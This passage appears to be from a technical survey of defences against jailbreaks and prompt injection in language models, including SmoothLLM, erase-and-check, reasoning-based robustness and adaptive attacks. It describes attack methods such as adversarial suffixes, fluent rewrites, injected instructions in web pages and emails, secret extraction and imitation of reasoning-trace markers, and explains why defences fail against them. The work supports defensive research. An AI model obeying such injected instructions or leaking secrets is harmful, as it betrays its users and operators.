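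*The Consensus Trap* proposes that agents take turns writing short pieces of a shared reasoning trace, so that a minority can correct a mistake before the group reaches an answer. In its experiments, this substantially improved accuracy when most agents were instructed to favour the same wrong answer. The supporting theorem shows expected progress towards the correct answer only if the sound agents' corrections outweigh the corrupted agents' influence, and the experiments did not establish the bounds it requires. Sharing a trace also removes the isolation between votes, since a single corrupted agent can write into every trace and influence every vote.

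In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) let agents exchange whole answers instead. Each agent scores the answers it receives and discards up to $F$ of the lowest-scoring ones, where $F$ is the largest number of unreliable neighbours an agent may have. If the network has enough connections, every answer an agent keeps scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. But the agent's own model assigns these scores, so a persuasive wrong answer can pass the filter.

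## The view that attacks are fragile enough to support a guarantee

Isolating votes does not help a chatbot that reads a single message, and noise certificates for such messages typically cover only one or two changed tokens. A fourth group of researchers relies instead on the fragility of attacks. Many known attacks stop working after a few random changes, so a defender who randomly alters every incoming prompt may break the attack while leaving an ordinary request readable. The group proves how likely this defence is to succeed, given an assumed degree of fragility.

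### SmoothLLM

In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) studied attacks that append a string of nonsense characters to a harmful request. An automated search had found strings that made two open models, Vicuna and Llama 2, comply with 98% and 51% of such requests. When the researchers changed a random 10% of the characters in each string, some kinds of change cut these rates below 1%.

Their defence alters the whole prompt, because the defender doesn't know where an attack begins or whether there is one:

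1. Make $N$ copies of the prompt and change a random $q$ per cent of the characters in each. The changes can be scattered replacements, a replaced block or insertions.
2. Run the model on every copy.
3. Apply a judge, a rule or model that sorts free-form responses into a few labels. Here it marks each response as harmful or not.
4. If more than half of the responses are harmful, return one of those at random. Otherwise return one of the others.

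Fewer than 1% of the suffix attacks succeeded on either model when the defence used scattered replacements and more than six copies. Even with two copies and 10% of the characters replaced, the success rate on Vicuna fell from 98% to 13.9%. The defence was weaker against attacks in which another language model rewrites the request in fluent prose. With ten copies and 5% of the characters changed, the success rate of these attacks fell from 82% to 47% on Vicuna and from 50% to 25% on GPT-4.

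Accuracy also fell on ordinary questions. Llama 2's score on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, dropped from 76.7% to 70.3% with 20 copies and a contiguous block of 5% of the characters replaced in each.

### The k-unstable assumption

To derive a guarantee, Robey and colleagues assume that each attack has a breaking point. A suffix is "k-unstable" if the attack always fails once $k$ or more of its characters have changed, and always succeeds with fewer changes. Let $r$ be the probability that a single altered copy leads to a harmless response. The copies are independent, and a tie counts in the defender's favour, so the defence succeeds with probability

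$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\,r^t(1-r)^{N-t}.$$

Under the assumption, $r$ is simply the probability that at least $k$ characters of the suffix change. Suppose the prompt has $m$ characters, the suffix has $m_S$ of them, and the defence replaces $M$ characters at random positions. The number $X$ of replacements that land in the suffix then satisfies

$$\Pr[X=i]=\binom{m_S}{i}\binom{m-m_S}{M-i}\Big/\binom{m}{M}.$$

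The full formula also allows for the 1% chance that a random replacement happens to be the original character.

The attacks on Llama 2 averaged 168 characters, of which 96 were suffix. Suppose $k$ is 8 and the defence uses ten copies. If it replaces 10% of the prompt, or 16 characters, $r$ is 0.79 and the defence succeeds 99.3% of the time. If it replaces 5%, or 8 characters, all 8 would have to fall in the suffix, so $r$ is only 0.009 and the defence almost never succeeds. With $k = 2$, replacing 5% would give an $r$ of 0.987. The guarantee therefore depends heavily on $k$, a property of the attack that the defender cannot observe in advance.

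Taken literally, the assumption is also very hard to satisfy, because it requires *every* string of the same length that differs from the suffix in $k$ or more places to fail. If two suffixes of equal length both work for the same request and differ in at least $k$ places, neither is k-unstable.

### Allowing some altered attacks to succeed

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption by changing more and more characters in attacks on Llama 2 and Vicuna. The success rate had no sharp breaking point. It fell quickly at first and then levelled off above zero, close to the curve

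$$\text{success rate after } i \text{ changes} \approx a\,e^{-bi}+c.$$

For suffix attacks on Llama 2 with scattered replacements, Kumarappan and Mehrotra estimated $a = 0.292$, $b = 0.376$ and $c = 0.013$, so about 4.4% of attacks still work after six changes, and 1.3% work however many characters change. They explain the exponential shape by supposing that an attack depends on a few critical characters. If each change hits one of them with probability $p$, the attack still works after $i$ changes with probability $(1-p)^i$. The success rate of fluent rewriting attacks fell more slowly and levelled off higher, which makes sense if they depend more on meaning than on exact spelling.

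The revised assumption allows for these survivors. A suffix is $(k,\varepsilon)$-unstable if, when the defence's random changes alter at least $k$ of its characters, the attack succeeds with probability at most $\varepsilon$. This gives the lower bound

$$r \ge (1-\varepsilon)\,\Pr[X\ge k],$$

which goes into the same voting formula as before. The bound gives the defence no credit for copies with fewer than $k$ changes, although many of those would also stop the attack.

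In the worked example, an organisation wants to stop at least 95% of suffix attacks on Llama 2 and accepts an $\varepsilon$ of 0.05. The fitted curve drops below 5% at $k = 6$. For a prompt of 240 characters with a 100-character suffix, the defence replaces 24 characters, and at least six land in the suffix with probability 0.978. So $r$ is at least 0.929, and a vote over ten copies stops the attack more than 99.99% of the time.

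The original assumption is too optimistic, although Kumarappan and Mehrotra describe it as too conservative. Setting $\varepsilon$ to zero raises the bound on $r$, so the older guarantee is stronger than the data support.

Their own calculation has a similar problem. The definition limits the success rate of *each* suffix, while the fitted curve is an average over many suffixes. Suppose that 5% of suffixes survive any number of changes and the other 95% break at once. The average success rate is 5%, as the calculation requires. But every copy of a surviving suffix still works, so the defence fails on 5% of attacks however many copies it uses, compared with about 0.002% under the bound. The levelling-off in the data could come from a small group of very robust attacks or from errors by the judge. Robey and colleagues found that a keyword-based judge counted some confused replies to garbled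 prompts as successful attacks. To support the stated guarantee, a defender would have to estimate $\varepsilon$ separately for each suffix and report how many suffixes meet the limit.

### Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing

SmoothLLM lowers the quality of ordinary answers partly because garbled prompts are unlike the text that models learn from. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) add a repair step in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*. Their defence randomly changes characters or words in each copy of the prompt, then restores fluent text with one of seven operations, such as correcting spelling, paraphrasing or summarizing. A small neural network can choose the operation for each prompt. The model answers the repaired copies, and a judge marks each response as an acceptance or a refusal. If most are acceptances, the system answers the user's original prompt. Otherwise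 it returns one of the refusals.

The accompanying theorem applies to any defence of this type and says how often a single copy must lead to a refusal. Let $r$ now be that refusal probability, and let $\delta$ be the acceptable probability that the vote fails. For the vote to fail, the observed share of refusals must be below one half, which is at least $r - 1/2$ less than its expected value. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of this is at most $e^{-2N(r-1/2)^2}$. Requiring that to be no more than $\delta$ and solving for $r$ gives

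$$r \ge \frac12+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

For an error of 0.05 and ten copies, the square root is 0.39, so each copy must lead to a refusal with a probability of at least 0.89. With 100 copies, the required probability falls to 0.62. With fewer than six, it exceeds 1, so the formula gives no guarantee at this error rate. Lin and colleagues call the bound tight, but an exact binomial calculation requires only about 0.70 for ten copies and 0.58 for 100, so the theorem is valid but stricter than necessary.

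The experiments used harmful requests from AdvBench. The table shows the results for Vicuna, with the neural network choosing the repairs. The last attack listed combines several strategies for getting past safety training.

| Measure | No defence | SmoothLLM | Disrupt-and-Rectify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success of optimized suffixes | 95.2% | 8.6% | 0% |
| Success of fluent rewriting | 98% | 52% | 20% |
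| Success of combined strategies | 80% | 52% | 38% |
| Accuracy at following ordinary instructions | 38.1% | 19.8% | 36.7% |

The repair step kept almost all of the model's usefulness and improved its resistance to attack. When the rewriting attack targeted the defended model directly, its success rate on Vicuna rose only slightly, to 22%. Lin and colleagues also tried a version with two copies, which cut the running time from 7.7 to 1.6 seconds per prompt. At most 1% of suffix attacks succeeded against it in tests, but the theorem gives no guarantee at 5% error for so few copies.

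### Which attacks the guarantee covers

The voting step in these theorems is sound because the altered copies of a fixed prompt are independent. The weak point is that the theorems start from $r$, the refusal rate on the attacked prompt itself, and a rate measured on one set of attacks does not bound the rate on a new one. If a new attack lowers $r$ below one half, extra copies make the attack more likely to succeed, just as extra votes favour a wrong mode. A noise certificate instead starts from the detector's average on the original request and, for any base function, bounds its average on every altered prompt in the perturbation set.

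Lin and colleagues try to connect the refusal probability $r$ to the strength of the random changes by writing $r(q) \ge r(0) + Lq$, where $q$ is the share of the prompt that the defence alters. They call $L$ a Lipschitz constant, but a Lipschitz constant limits how fast a function can change, whereas this inequality requires the refusal probability to rise at some minimum rate. Nothing in the mathematics ensures that it will, so the inequality is another form of the assumption that attacks are fragile.

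The reported results include attacks that don't meet the theorem's condition. If every rewritten prompt had met the condition for 5% error, only about 5% of the attacks on Vicuna should have succeeded. But 20% succeeded, so at least 16% of the prompts did not meet it. For the combined strategies, the share is at least 35%.

Attacks that work through meaning are the clearest problem. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, collected 100 fluent jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources and ran them on six open models. Such prompts may use a fictional setting or an invented role, and they have no nonsense suffix that a few changes could break. In one case study, SmoothLLM's random character changes made the attacks more successful. Nobody had designed these prompts to defeat the defences. Pratap and colleagues point out that when an attack violates the assumption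 behind a certificate, the certificate does not apply, and the user has only the model's own protection.

Supporters of this approach reply that a realistic assumption is more useful than a worst case that no practical system can meet. Kumarappan and Mehrotra argue that an organisation can choose a tolerable risk, measure how quickly current attacks fail as the prompt is changed, and then set the number of copies and how heavily to change each one. This is a reasonable way to tune a defence, because engineers have to choose their settings somehow and worst-case certificates for one or two tokens give little assurance against a 20-token suffix. Another argument for the approach is that the suffix search took about 256,000 model queries per attack, while SmoothLLM typically needs at most 20 to defend against it.

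But the reply only supports a forecast of how well the defence will work, which is weaker than a certificate. Kumarappan and Mehrotra say that defenders must refit the curve for each combination of model and attack, and they tested only models with 7 billion parameters. Their threat model also excludes attackers who adjust a suffix in response to the altered copies. Attackers who can choose their method will favour those that survive random changes, so measurements on past attacks will tend to overstate future protection.

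### Erase-and-check

A guarantee against long suffixes can hold without assuming that attacks are fragile. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, introduced erase-and-check, which uses a safety filter much like the request detector. The filter checks the whole prompt, then the prompt without its last token, without its last two tokens, and so on up to a limit of $d$ deleted tokens. If the filter flags any of these versions as harmful, the system rejects the prompt.

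Suppose an attacker adds a 20-token suffix to a harmful request and $d$ is at least 20. After 20 deletions, the filter reads exactly the original request. If it would have flagged that request alone, the system must reject the attacked prompt, whatever the suffix says. Let $H(P)$ be 1 if the filter flags request $P$ and 0 otherwise, and let $E$ be the same for the whole procedure. For harmful requests drawn from any distribution and any suffix $s$ of at most $d$ tokens,

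$$\mathbb{E}_P[E(P+s)] \ge \mathbb{E}_P[H(P)].$$

The theorem also covers a filter that samples its answers. If the filter flags the original request with probability 0.9, the procedure has at least a 0.9 probability of rejecting each version that adds a covered suffix. Repeated sampling then only measures the filter's accuracy on unattacked requests.

With Llama 2 as the filter, Kumar and colleagues certified an average detection rate of 92% on the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, using 60,000 samples to estimate the rate to within one percentage point. A small DistilBERT classifier they trained for the task detected all 120 requests in its test set. These rates apply to every covered suffix length, so a larger $d$ extends the certificate to longer suffixes without lowering either rate.

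This is possible because one flagged version is enough to flag the whole prompt. Kumar and colleagues prove that if the system required a majority of the versions to be flagged, it could certify suffixes of at most $d/2$ tokens. The certificate doesn't stop an attacker from making a harmless prompt look harmful. The researchers consider such attacks unlikely, since the user would only get their own request rejected.

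The price is a large number of checks, which grows quickly as the attacker gains freedom. For a 40-token prompt and $d = 20$:

- If the attacker can add only a suffix, the filter reads 21 versions.
- If they can insert one block anywhere, it reads 611.
- If they can scatter tokens throughout the prompt, it would have to read about 620 billion.

In the scattered case, the DistilBERT version took 0.32 seconds per prompt to cover two added tokens, 4.59 seconds for four and 28.11 seconds for six.

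Every extra check also adds a chance of a false alarm. "Explain how to kill a Python process" is harmless, but it looks alarming without its last two words. If a filter had an independent 0.5% chance of wrongly flagging each shortened version of a prompt, it would reject about 10% of harmless prompts with 21 checks and about 95% with 611. Real errors are not independent. Kumar and colleagues reduced them by training DistilBERT on shortened harmless prompts. In the suffix setting, their system accepted at least 97% of harmless prompts with either filter.

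Other researchers report larger drawbacks. Lin and colleagues found that erase-and-check reduced Vicuna's accuracy at following ordinary instructions from 38.1% to 19.3%, although it stopped all the suffix attacks on that model and 94% of the rewriting attacks. In *SoK*, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested several jailbreak defences on two newer open models and found that protection can substantially increase wrongful refusals and reduce usefulness and speed.

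The theorem requires that deleting the attacker's additions leaves a request that the filter classifies as harmful. If the attacker rewrites the request itself, deleting tokens may never produce such a request. When Pratap and colleagues tested erase-and-check on fluent prompts, the attacks succeeded at exactly the same rate however many tokens the procedure could delete.

Kumar and colleagues also tested a faster variant that checks only a random selection of the shortened versions. When it checked 30% of them, it detected more than 90% of harmful requests with optimized suffixes of up to 20 tokens, in under 0.03 seconds per prompt. The selection includes the exact original request only about 30% of the time, so most of these detections must come from versions that still contain part of the suffix or have lost part of the request. This variant therefore has no certificate, and it works largely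 because the attacks are fragile.

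## The view that longer reasoning should be judged by attack tests

Researchers in a fifth group attack long reasoning as hard as they can and measure how often the attacks succeed, without trying to prove anything about the reasoning.

Supporters of attack tests argue that a noise certificate typically covers only one or two replaced tokens, while someone attacking a chatbot can rewrite a whole message, add pages of text or plant instructions on a website. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, point out that developers cannot know in advance every change an attacker might make. Longer reasoning doesn't require a list of those changes. It also tends to improve ordinary answers, whereas masking or garbling a prompt makes them worse. If longer reasoning lowers the success rate of many attacks, an operator benefits even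 without a theorem that guarantees the result.

### Attacks on o1 at different levels of effort

Zaremba and colleagues, at OpenAI, tested o1-preview and o1-mini, two early reasoning models. They varied how much the models reasoned and measured how often the models did what the attacker wanted. They did not train the models to resist these attacks.

In the main tests, the model had to solve a mathematics problem and ignore a marked block of text controlled by the attacker. The attacker wanted one of three wrong answers: 42, the correct answer plus 1, or the correct answer times 7. For the duck problem, these would be 42, 19 and 126. Some attacks filled the block with many examples of the wrong behaviour. In others, a second language model wrote an attack, received the target's response and tried again, up to 25 times.

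With a fixed number of examples in the block, the attack's success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The same happened in most settings when the model answered a question from a web page that contained planted instructions. Sometimes the success rate rose before it fell, because with very little reasoning the model failed to follow the attacker's pattern at all.

If one attack fails in all 300 independent runs, its true success rate is below 1% with 95% confidence, but this bound does not apply to a different attack.

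The clearest gains came on tasks with a single right answer and an explicit rule about what to ignore. Results for harmful requests were mixed. More reasoning helped against 35 known jailbreaks, even when the researchers scored only the worst tenth of responses to each request. But when the attacking model could rephrase a request freely, it succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning effort. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity, because once the attacker removes the malicious intent from a request, answering it may no longer break the model's rules, even though the grader still counts the answer as harmful. If so, more reasoning cannot help until the rules define more precisely what the model should refuse.

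Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning effort, without knowing which level they faced. They continued until they had 20 successful prompts for each level, then tried each prompt on the other four levels.

| Measure | Lowest effort | Second | Third | Fourth | Highest effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
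| Success of attacks found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

Attacking the highest level took about twice as many attempts as attacking the lowest, which is a useful improvement, but the testers found all 20 prompts at every level.

Attackers can also interfere with the reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini reason much less than usual, which left it more vulnerable, though o1-preview resisted this better. At every effort level except the lowest, attacks also succeeded more often on the longest 5% of traces than on those of median length. The researchers suspect that the model had become stuck in unproductive loops, and they call causing this deliberately "nerd sniping". So although a higher effort setting helps on average, a long trace is not evidence that a particular answer is safe.

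### When the attacker can see the trace

OpenAI hides o1's reasoning from users. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) asked how much the benefit of longer reasoning depends on hiding it. They tested 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and set reasoning budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens. When a trace reached its budget, they ended it and asked for the final answer. If the model tried to stop early, they added the word "Wait" to keep it going.

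When only the final answer counted, longer reasoning helped against two of three kinds of attack:

- In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. The share of these instructions that QwQ-32B ignored rose from about 35% to 75%.
- In prompt extraction, the attacker tries to make the model reveal a secret in its instructions. QwQ-32B's resistance rose from about 60% to 80%.
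- For openly harmful requests, the refusal rate barely changed. For Qwen3-8B it stayed near 70%.

Wu and colleagues attribute the gains to explicit instructions in their prompts, such as an instruction to ignore any commands found in the data. More reasoning gave the model more opportunity to notice and apply these instructions, which fits the results for o1.

The pattern reversed when they counted an attack as successful if the malicious content appeared anywhere in the trace. For a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, robustness to prompt injection fell from about 90% at 100 tokens to below 20% at 16,000. The reason is partly arithmetic. If every token has at least a probability $p_*$ of revealing something harmful, given the text before it, then a trace of $L$ tokens does so with probability at least

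$$1-(1-p_*)^L.$$

With $p_*$ at one in 10,000, this is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000.

How much this matters depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker who wants to change the final answer gains little if the model mentions the planted instruction in its trace and then rejects it, but one who wants a secret or dangerous directions can read them in the trace. Hiding the trace doesn't fully solve the problem, because some models can call other software while they reason. When Wu and colleagues simulated this, the robustness of Phi-4-reasoning fell from 100% to about 87% as its budget grew from 100 to 8,000 tokens. Voting over final answers would not help here, since the model can reveal a secret or send an email during a single trace, before the vote.

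Reasoning can also make a hidden instruction easier for a model to carry out. *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection*, a 2026 study of attacks on AI agents, found that switching on Qwen-Flash's reasoning raised attack success in nearly all scenarios. In a simulated banking task, one attack's success rate rose from 33% to 66%. The study's proposed explanation is that the model became better at completing complicated injected tasks but no better at recognising them as malicious.

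### Does reasoning help only models that are already robust?

o1 also gained little against altered images. One test used Attack-Bard, a set of 200 photographs that researchers had changed to mislead image-reading models. More reasoning reduced the attacks' success rate only from 46% to 39%, according to McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get Rich or Die Scaling*. They propose that extra computation helps more when the model's training data resembles the components of the attacked input. A model can follow an instruction to resist manipulation only if it still understands what it is looking at.

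To test this, they compared three versions of LLaVA, a small open model that takes images and text as input. The versions differed in how much adversarial training (training on deliberately altered images) they had received. The table shows their accuracy on Attack-Bard.

| Adversarial training | Without reasoning | With step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| Light | 56.0% | 65.5% |
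| Heavy | 62.0% | 73.0% |

Only the two trained versions had statistically significant gains, but the untrained version gained 13 images out of 200, not far from 19 and 22 for the others, so the contrast is weaker than it sounds. Two much larger models without adversarial training fit the hypothesis better. On attacked images, reasoning added 0.5 points for Llama-3.2-Vision-90B and 5 for Qwen-2.5-VL-72B, compared with 5 and 10.5 on unaltered images.

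McDonald and colleagues also ran white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full access to the model and can adjust the image step by step. They stated a defensive instruction in the prompt up to five times. Stating it five times raised the average number of steps to a successful attack from 25 to 63 for the heavily trained version, but only from 6 to 7 for the untrained version. This experiment lengthened the prompt, not the reasoning, and an attack that takes more steps can still succeed. A more direct test used InternVL 3.5, a reasoning model with about 20 billion parameters. Thousands of extra reasoning tokens made it significantly more robust only after the researchers had adversarially trained the part that processes images.

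### One long trace or many voted traces

Most of this evidence comes from lengthening a single trace. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) treats long traces and votes over many traces as different algorithms with different failure modes, and warns against comparing them as a single "budget" of computation. A longer trace can change the probability that the model follows the attacker, while voting leaves that probability unchanged for each trace and makes the most likely answer more likely to be selected.

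Suppose an attack succeeds on 60% of single runs. A vote over 15 runs raises the attack's success rate to 79%. If longer reasoning first cuts the single-run rate to 30%, the same vote lowers it to 5%. Voting may therefore make long reasoning much more robust where it already works and less robust where it doesn't, but Wu and colleagues say that the robustness of parallel traces remains largely unexplored.

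The available evidence on voting is discouraging. *SecInfer* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that self-consistency gives only limited protection against prompt injection, because the planted instruction pushes most samples towards the same wrong result. In one example, four of five responses carried out the attacker's task. The paper's own defence gives the model different reasoning instructions for each sample. For free-form tasks, it then groups similar responses and uses a judge model to pick the group that best fits the user's request. In the example above, the defence found the one good response. Liu and colleagues report that it also withstood six attacks designed specifically against it. However, for free-form tasks it depends on the judge instead of a majority, and an attacker may be able to mislead the judge too.

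### Altering a trace midway

Another way to test reasoning is to damage it and see whether the model recovers. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine open reasoning models on 600 mathematics problems that all nine had solved. They cut each model's own reasoning trace at one of five points, between 10% and 90% of the way through, and applied one of seven changes. Some changes were harmless, such as a correct step written by another model or a paraphrase of the trace so far. Others added random characters, an unrelated Wikipedia passage, a wrong step or a false mathematical fact.

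The model then continued from the altered trace eight times. Von Recum and colleagues call it "majority-robust" on a problem if at least five of the eight continuations reach the correct answer. This is a weak test for a single problem, since a model that recovers only half the time would pass it 36% of the time. Across hundreds of problems, however, it estimates average recovery well.

Most models recovered almost every time. Larger models did better, and early changes did more damage than late ones. The paraphrase did the most harm, even though it kept the meaning intact. It removed expressions of doubt such as "wait" and "let me check", and the models then continued in the same confident style. About 15% of sentences expressed doubt in ordinary traces, compared with about 8% after a paraphrase. For most models the continued reasoning was also much shorter. Adding "Wait" after a change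 improved recovery in many cases, most of all when an unrelated line of reasoning had interrupted a trace early.

Recovery takes extra computation. Inserting the Wikipedia passage more than tripled the length of the traces on average, although the increase varied greatly between models. An attacker who fails to change an answer could still greatly increase the computation needed to produce it.

Models recover less well from mistakes in reasoning they didn't generate. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models partly finished GSM8K solutions that contained errors. A calculation error lowered the accuracy of small models by 50–60% and that of larger models by far less.

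Neither study used an attacker who searches for the most damaging change. Attackers usually can't edit a model's trace, but they can write text that imitates one. *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (2026) tested this on three models with 100 prompts, each repeated ten times. All three resisted most attempts, but placing the text inside the markers that normally enclose a model's reasoning raised the success rate on GLM-5.3-Flash from 3.8% to 13.4%. The effect differed across models.

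### Randomness can hide a weakness

A weak attack can make a defence look more robust than it is, and sampling makes strong attacks harder to find. Chen and colleagues ran the same white-box attack on deterministic and randomized defences. With four deterministic defences on each of three models, the model refused none of the 50 harmful prompts in 11 of the 12 combinations and 2% in the other. Refusal rates with the randomized defences were 62–88%, with SmoothLLM at the low end, but Chen and colleagues call these figures a loose upper bound on the true robustness.

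The attack improves a suffix by trying small variations and keeping the best one, but randomness makes it hard to tell which is best. Suppose two suffixes work 50% and 51% of the time. An attacker who sees only whether each run succeeds would need about 5,000 runs of each suffix just to reduce the typical random error to the size of the difference. With up to 512 variations to compare at every step, as in Chen and colleagues' attack, a search can stall even when much better suffixes exist.

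Random changes also break some attacks outright, and a refusal rate of 80% doesn't show how much comes from real protection and how much from the attacker's search failing. An attacker can reduce the noise by averaging over more runs, so apparent protection may disappear when the attack uses more compute.

### Adaptive attacks on published defences

Even without this complication, developers have often overestimated their defences. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, adapting their attacks to each defence and assuming an attacker with plenty of computing power. Developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12 defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

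Two of these defences try to keep the model focused on the user's request, one by marking the trusted text and the other by repeating the request. A standard set of fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against them, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. In an attack competition, over 500 participants found 265 successful attacks on the first defence and 178 on the second. The original measurements may have been accurate for the attacks the defences' developers tried, but they were poor predictions of what a determined attacker could do.

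### How current models fare

Developers now search for such attacks on a large scale. OpenAI reports in its *GPT-5.6* system card that it spent more than 700,000 hours of processor time looking for jailbreaks that work on many requests. It also says that it fixes and retests the jailbreaks people report.

Measured attack success rates are low. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports the results of an August 2026 update, in which OpenAI's automated attacker succeeded on about 0.05% of direct attempts to override GPT-5.6 Sol's instructions. Instructions hidden in emails, web pages and other material worked more often, on 3.77% of attempts against Sol and on 3.32% and 2.94% against the other two models in the family, Terra and Luna. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had achieved the best result so far on a prompt-injection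 benchmark run by Gray Swan, an outside testing company.

A model that resists weaker attackers can still fail against a stronger one. *Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model to attack AI agents. Attackers trained with two earlier methods never succeeded against Luna or Terra, even with ten attempts per test case. The new attacker succeeded within ten attempts on 93.8% of cases for Luna and 45.0% for Terra. Its single-attempt success rate against Terra was 18.3%, well above the 3.32% in OpenAI's tests, although the two sets of tasks differ. Without further training, it also succeeded on 47.3% of cases against the newer GPT-6-Luna. A tester using only the earlier methods would have given every GPT-5.6 model in the study a perfect score.

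These results reveal little about how much of current models' robustness comes from longer reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes the company's next model as much harder to jailbreak and credits new training techniques. OpenAI also runs its safety evaluations at the lowest reasoning settings because most people use the models that way, according to its *GPT-5.6 August Updates*. Yin and colleagues set their target models to medium reasoning effort in the main tests. That amount of reasoning did not stop a well-trained attacker, but the main results don't show how much it helped.

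## Does sampling alone limit what a changed prompt can do?

Repeated sampling measures how a model answers one prompt. It doesn't limit how the model answers a different prompt, however many runs the vote includes. Proving a limit requires a further fact about either the model or noise that the defender adds.

### Two models that agree on one prompt

Let $x$ be the duck problem and $x'$ the same problem with "ducks" replaced by "birds". The correct answer to both is 18. On both prompts, a steady model answers 18 on 99% of runs and 26 on the other 1%. A brittle model does the same on $x$ but always answers 26 on $x'$. A programmer could build the brittle model by adding a rule that looks for the word "birds".

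Suppose someone wants to certify that the model's most common answer survives this change, using only answers sampled on $x$:

1. On $x$, both models give every answer with the same probability, so any set of sampled answers is equally likely to come from either.
2. A procedure that looks only at those answers must therefore certify the two models equally often.
3. Any certificate for the brittle model is false, so a procedure with a 5% error rate can certify it at most 5% of the time.
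4. The same procedure can then certify the steady model at most 5% of the time, although that model really does withstand the change.

A procedure that ignored the answers and issued certificates at random 5% of the time would do just as well. The argument doesn't depend on the number of samples, so a larger sample cannot help.

Voting makes the brittle model look even better on $x$. A single run is wrong 1% of the time, a vote over three runs is wrong 0.03% of the time, and a vote over 15 runs is wrong less than once in a trillion times. On $x'$ the vote is always wrong. If the model still answered 18 on 1% of runs on $x'$, voting would make that correct answer just as rare. Li and Long write that consensus without labels "certifies stability, not correctness", but this is stability across repeated runs of one prompt.

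Real models usually treat similar prompts similarly, and the argument does not imply that they will behave like the brittle one. It shows only that evidence from $x$ alone cannot rule out such behaviour. A tester could also sample the altered prompts, but perturbation sets in language are usually far too large to sample in full.

Removing the sampling error would not help either. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) calculates bounds on the probability that a response to a given prompt meets some requirement, such as containing no private data. Its program repeatedly extends the most probable unfinished response by one token and adds up the probabilities of finished responses that pass and of those that fail. The bounds hold with certainty, and the gap between them is the probability not yet assigned to either group. Wadhwa and colleagues ran the program on models with 4 to 70 billion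 parameters. But the bounds cover one prompt at a time, and the brittle model would pass on $x$. To cover many prompts, they estimate the risky share from a random sample, which doesn't cover the worst prompt an attacker could choose.

### How much movement a vote can absorb

A certificate becomes possible once someone can prove that the altered prompt moves the model's answers only a little. The usual measure is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the changes in the answers' probabilities:

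$$\mathrm{TV}(x, x') = \frac12 \sum_a \big|p_a(x) - p_a(x')\big|.$$

If the answers 18, 26 and 14 have probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 on the original prompt and 0.5, 0.35 and 0.15 on the altered one, the distance is $\frac12(0.1 + 0.15 + 0.05) = 0.15$. This is also the largest change in the probability of any single answer or group of answers. The distance is 0 for the steady model and 0.99 for the brittle one.

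Suppose the distance is at most $t$ for every prompt in the perturbation set. The leading answer A can then lose at most $t$, and a rival B can gain at most $t$, so

$$p_A(x') - p_B(x') \ge p_A(x) - p_B(x) - 2t.$$

A vote margin above $2t$ therefore survives every allowed change. In the duck example the margin is 0.4, so 18 remains the mode for any $t$ below 0.2. At exactly 0.2, the change could move 0.2 from 18 to 26, leaving both at 0.4.

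Sampling is useful here because it measures the margin. If the measured margin between two answers chosen in advance is 0.4 over 1,000 runs, then by Hoeffding's inequality the true margin is above 0.32 with 95% confidence, which is enough to tolerate a $t$ of 0.16. More runs would bring the tolerable $t$ closer to 0.2, but they can't measure the actual $t$.

### What temperature smooths

Decoding randomness might seem to provide such a $t$, since sampling at a higher temperature spreads probability more evenly over tokens. The model first gives each possible next token a score $z_i$, and the software converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula

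$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

where $T$ is the temperature. Suppose a changed prompt moves every score by at most $\Delta$. The numerator and the denominator can each change by a factor of at most $e^{\Delta/T}$, so no probability changes by a factor of more than $e^{2\Delta/T}$. *From Small to Large* (2025) uses the same algebra for attention, the part of a language model that decides how much weight each token gives to the others. For the next token, it leads to

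$$\mathrm{TV} \le \tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{2T}\right).$$

If a changed prompt moves each token's score by at most 0.1, the next-token probabilities differ by at most 5 percentage points at temperature 1 and 10 at temperature 0.5. This limit approaches 100 percentage points as the temperature approaches zero, because at zero the model always picks the highest-scoring token, and a tiny change in scores can switch its choice when two tokens are nearly tied.

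Temperature limits sensitivity to changes in the final scores, but it doesn't affect how far those scores move when an altered prompt passes through the network. At temperature 1, a shift of 4.6 in the scores can lower a token's probability from 99% to 1%. Nothing in the sampling step prevents one replaced word from causing a shift that large.

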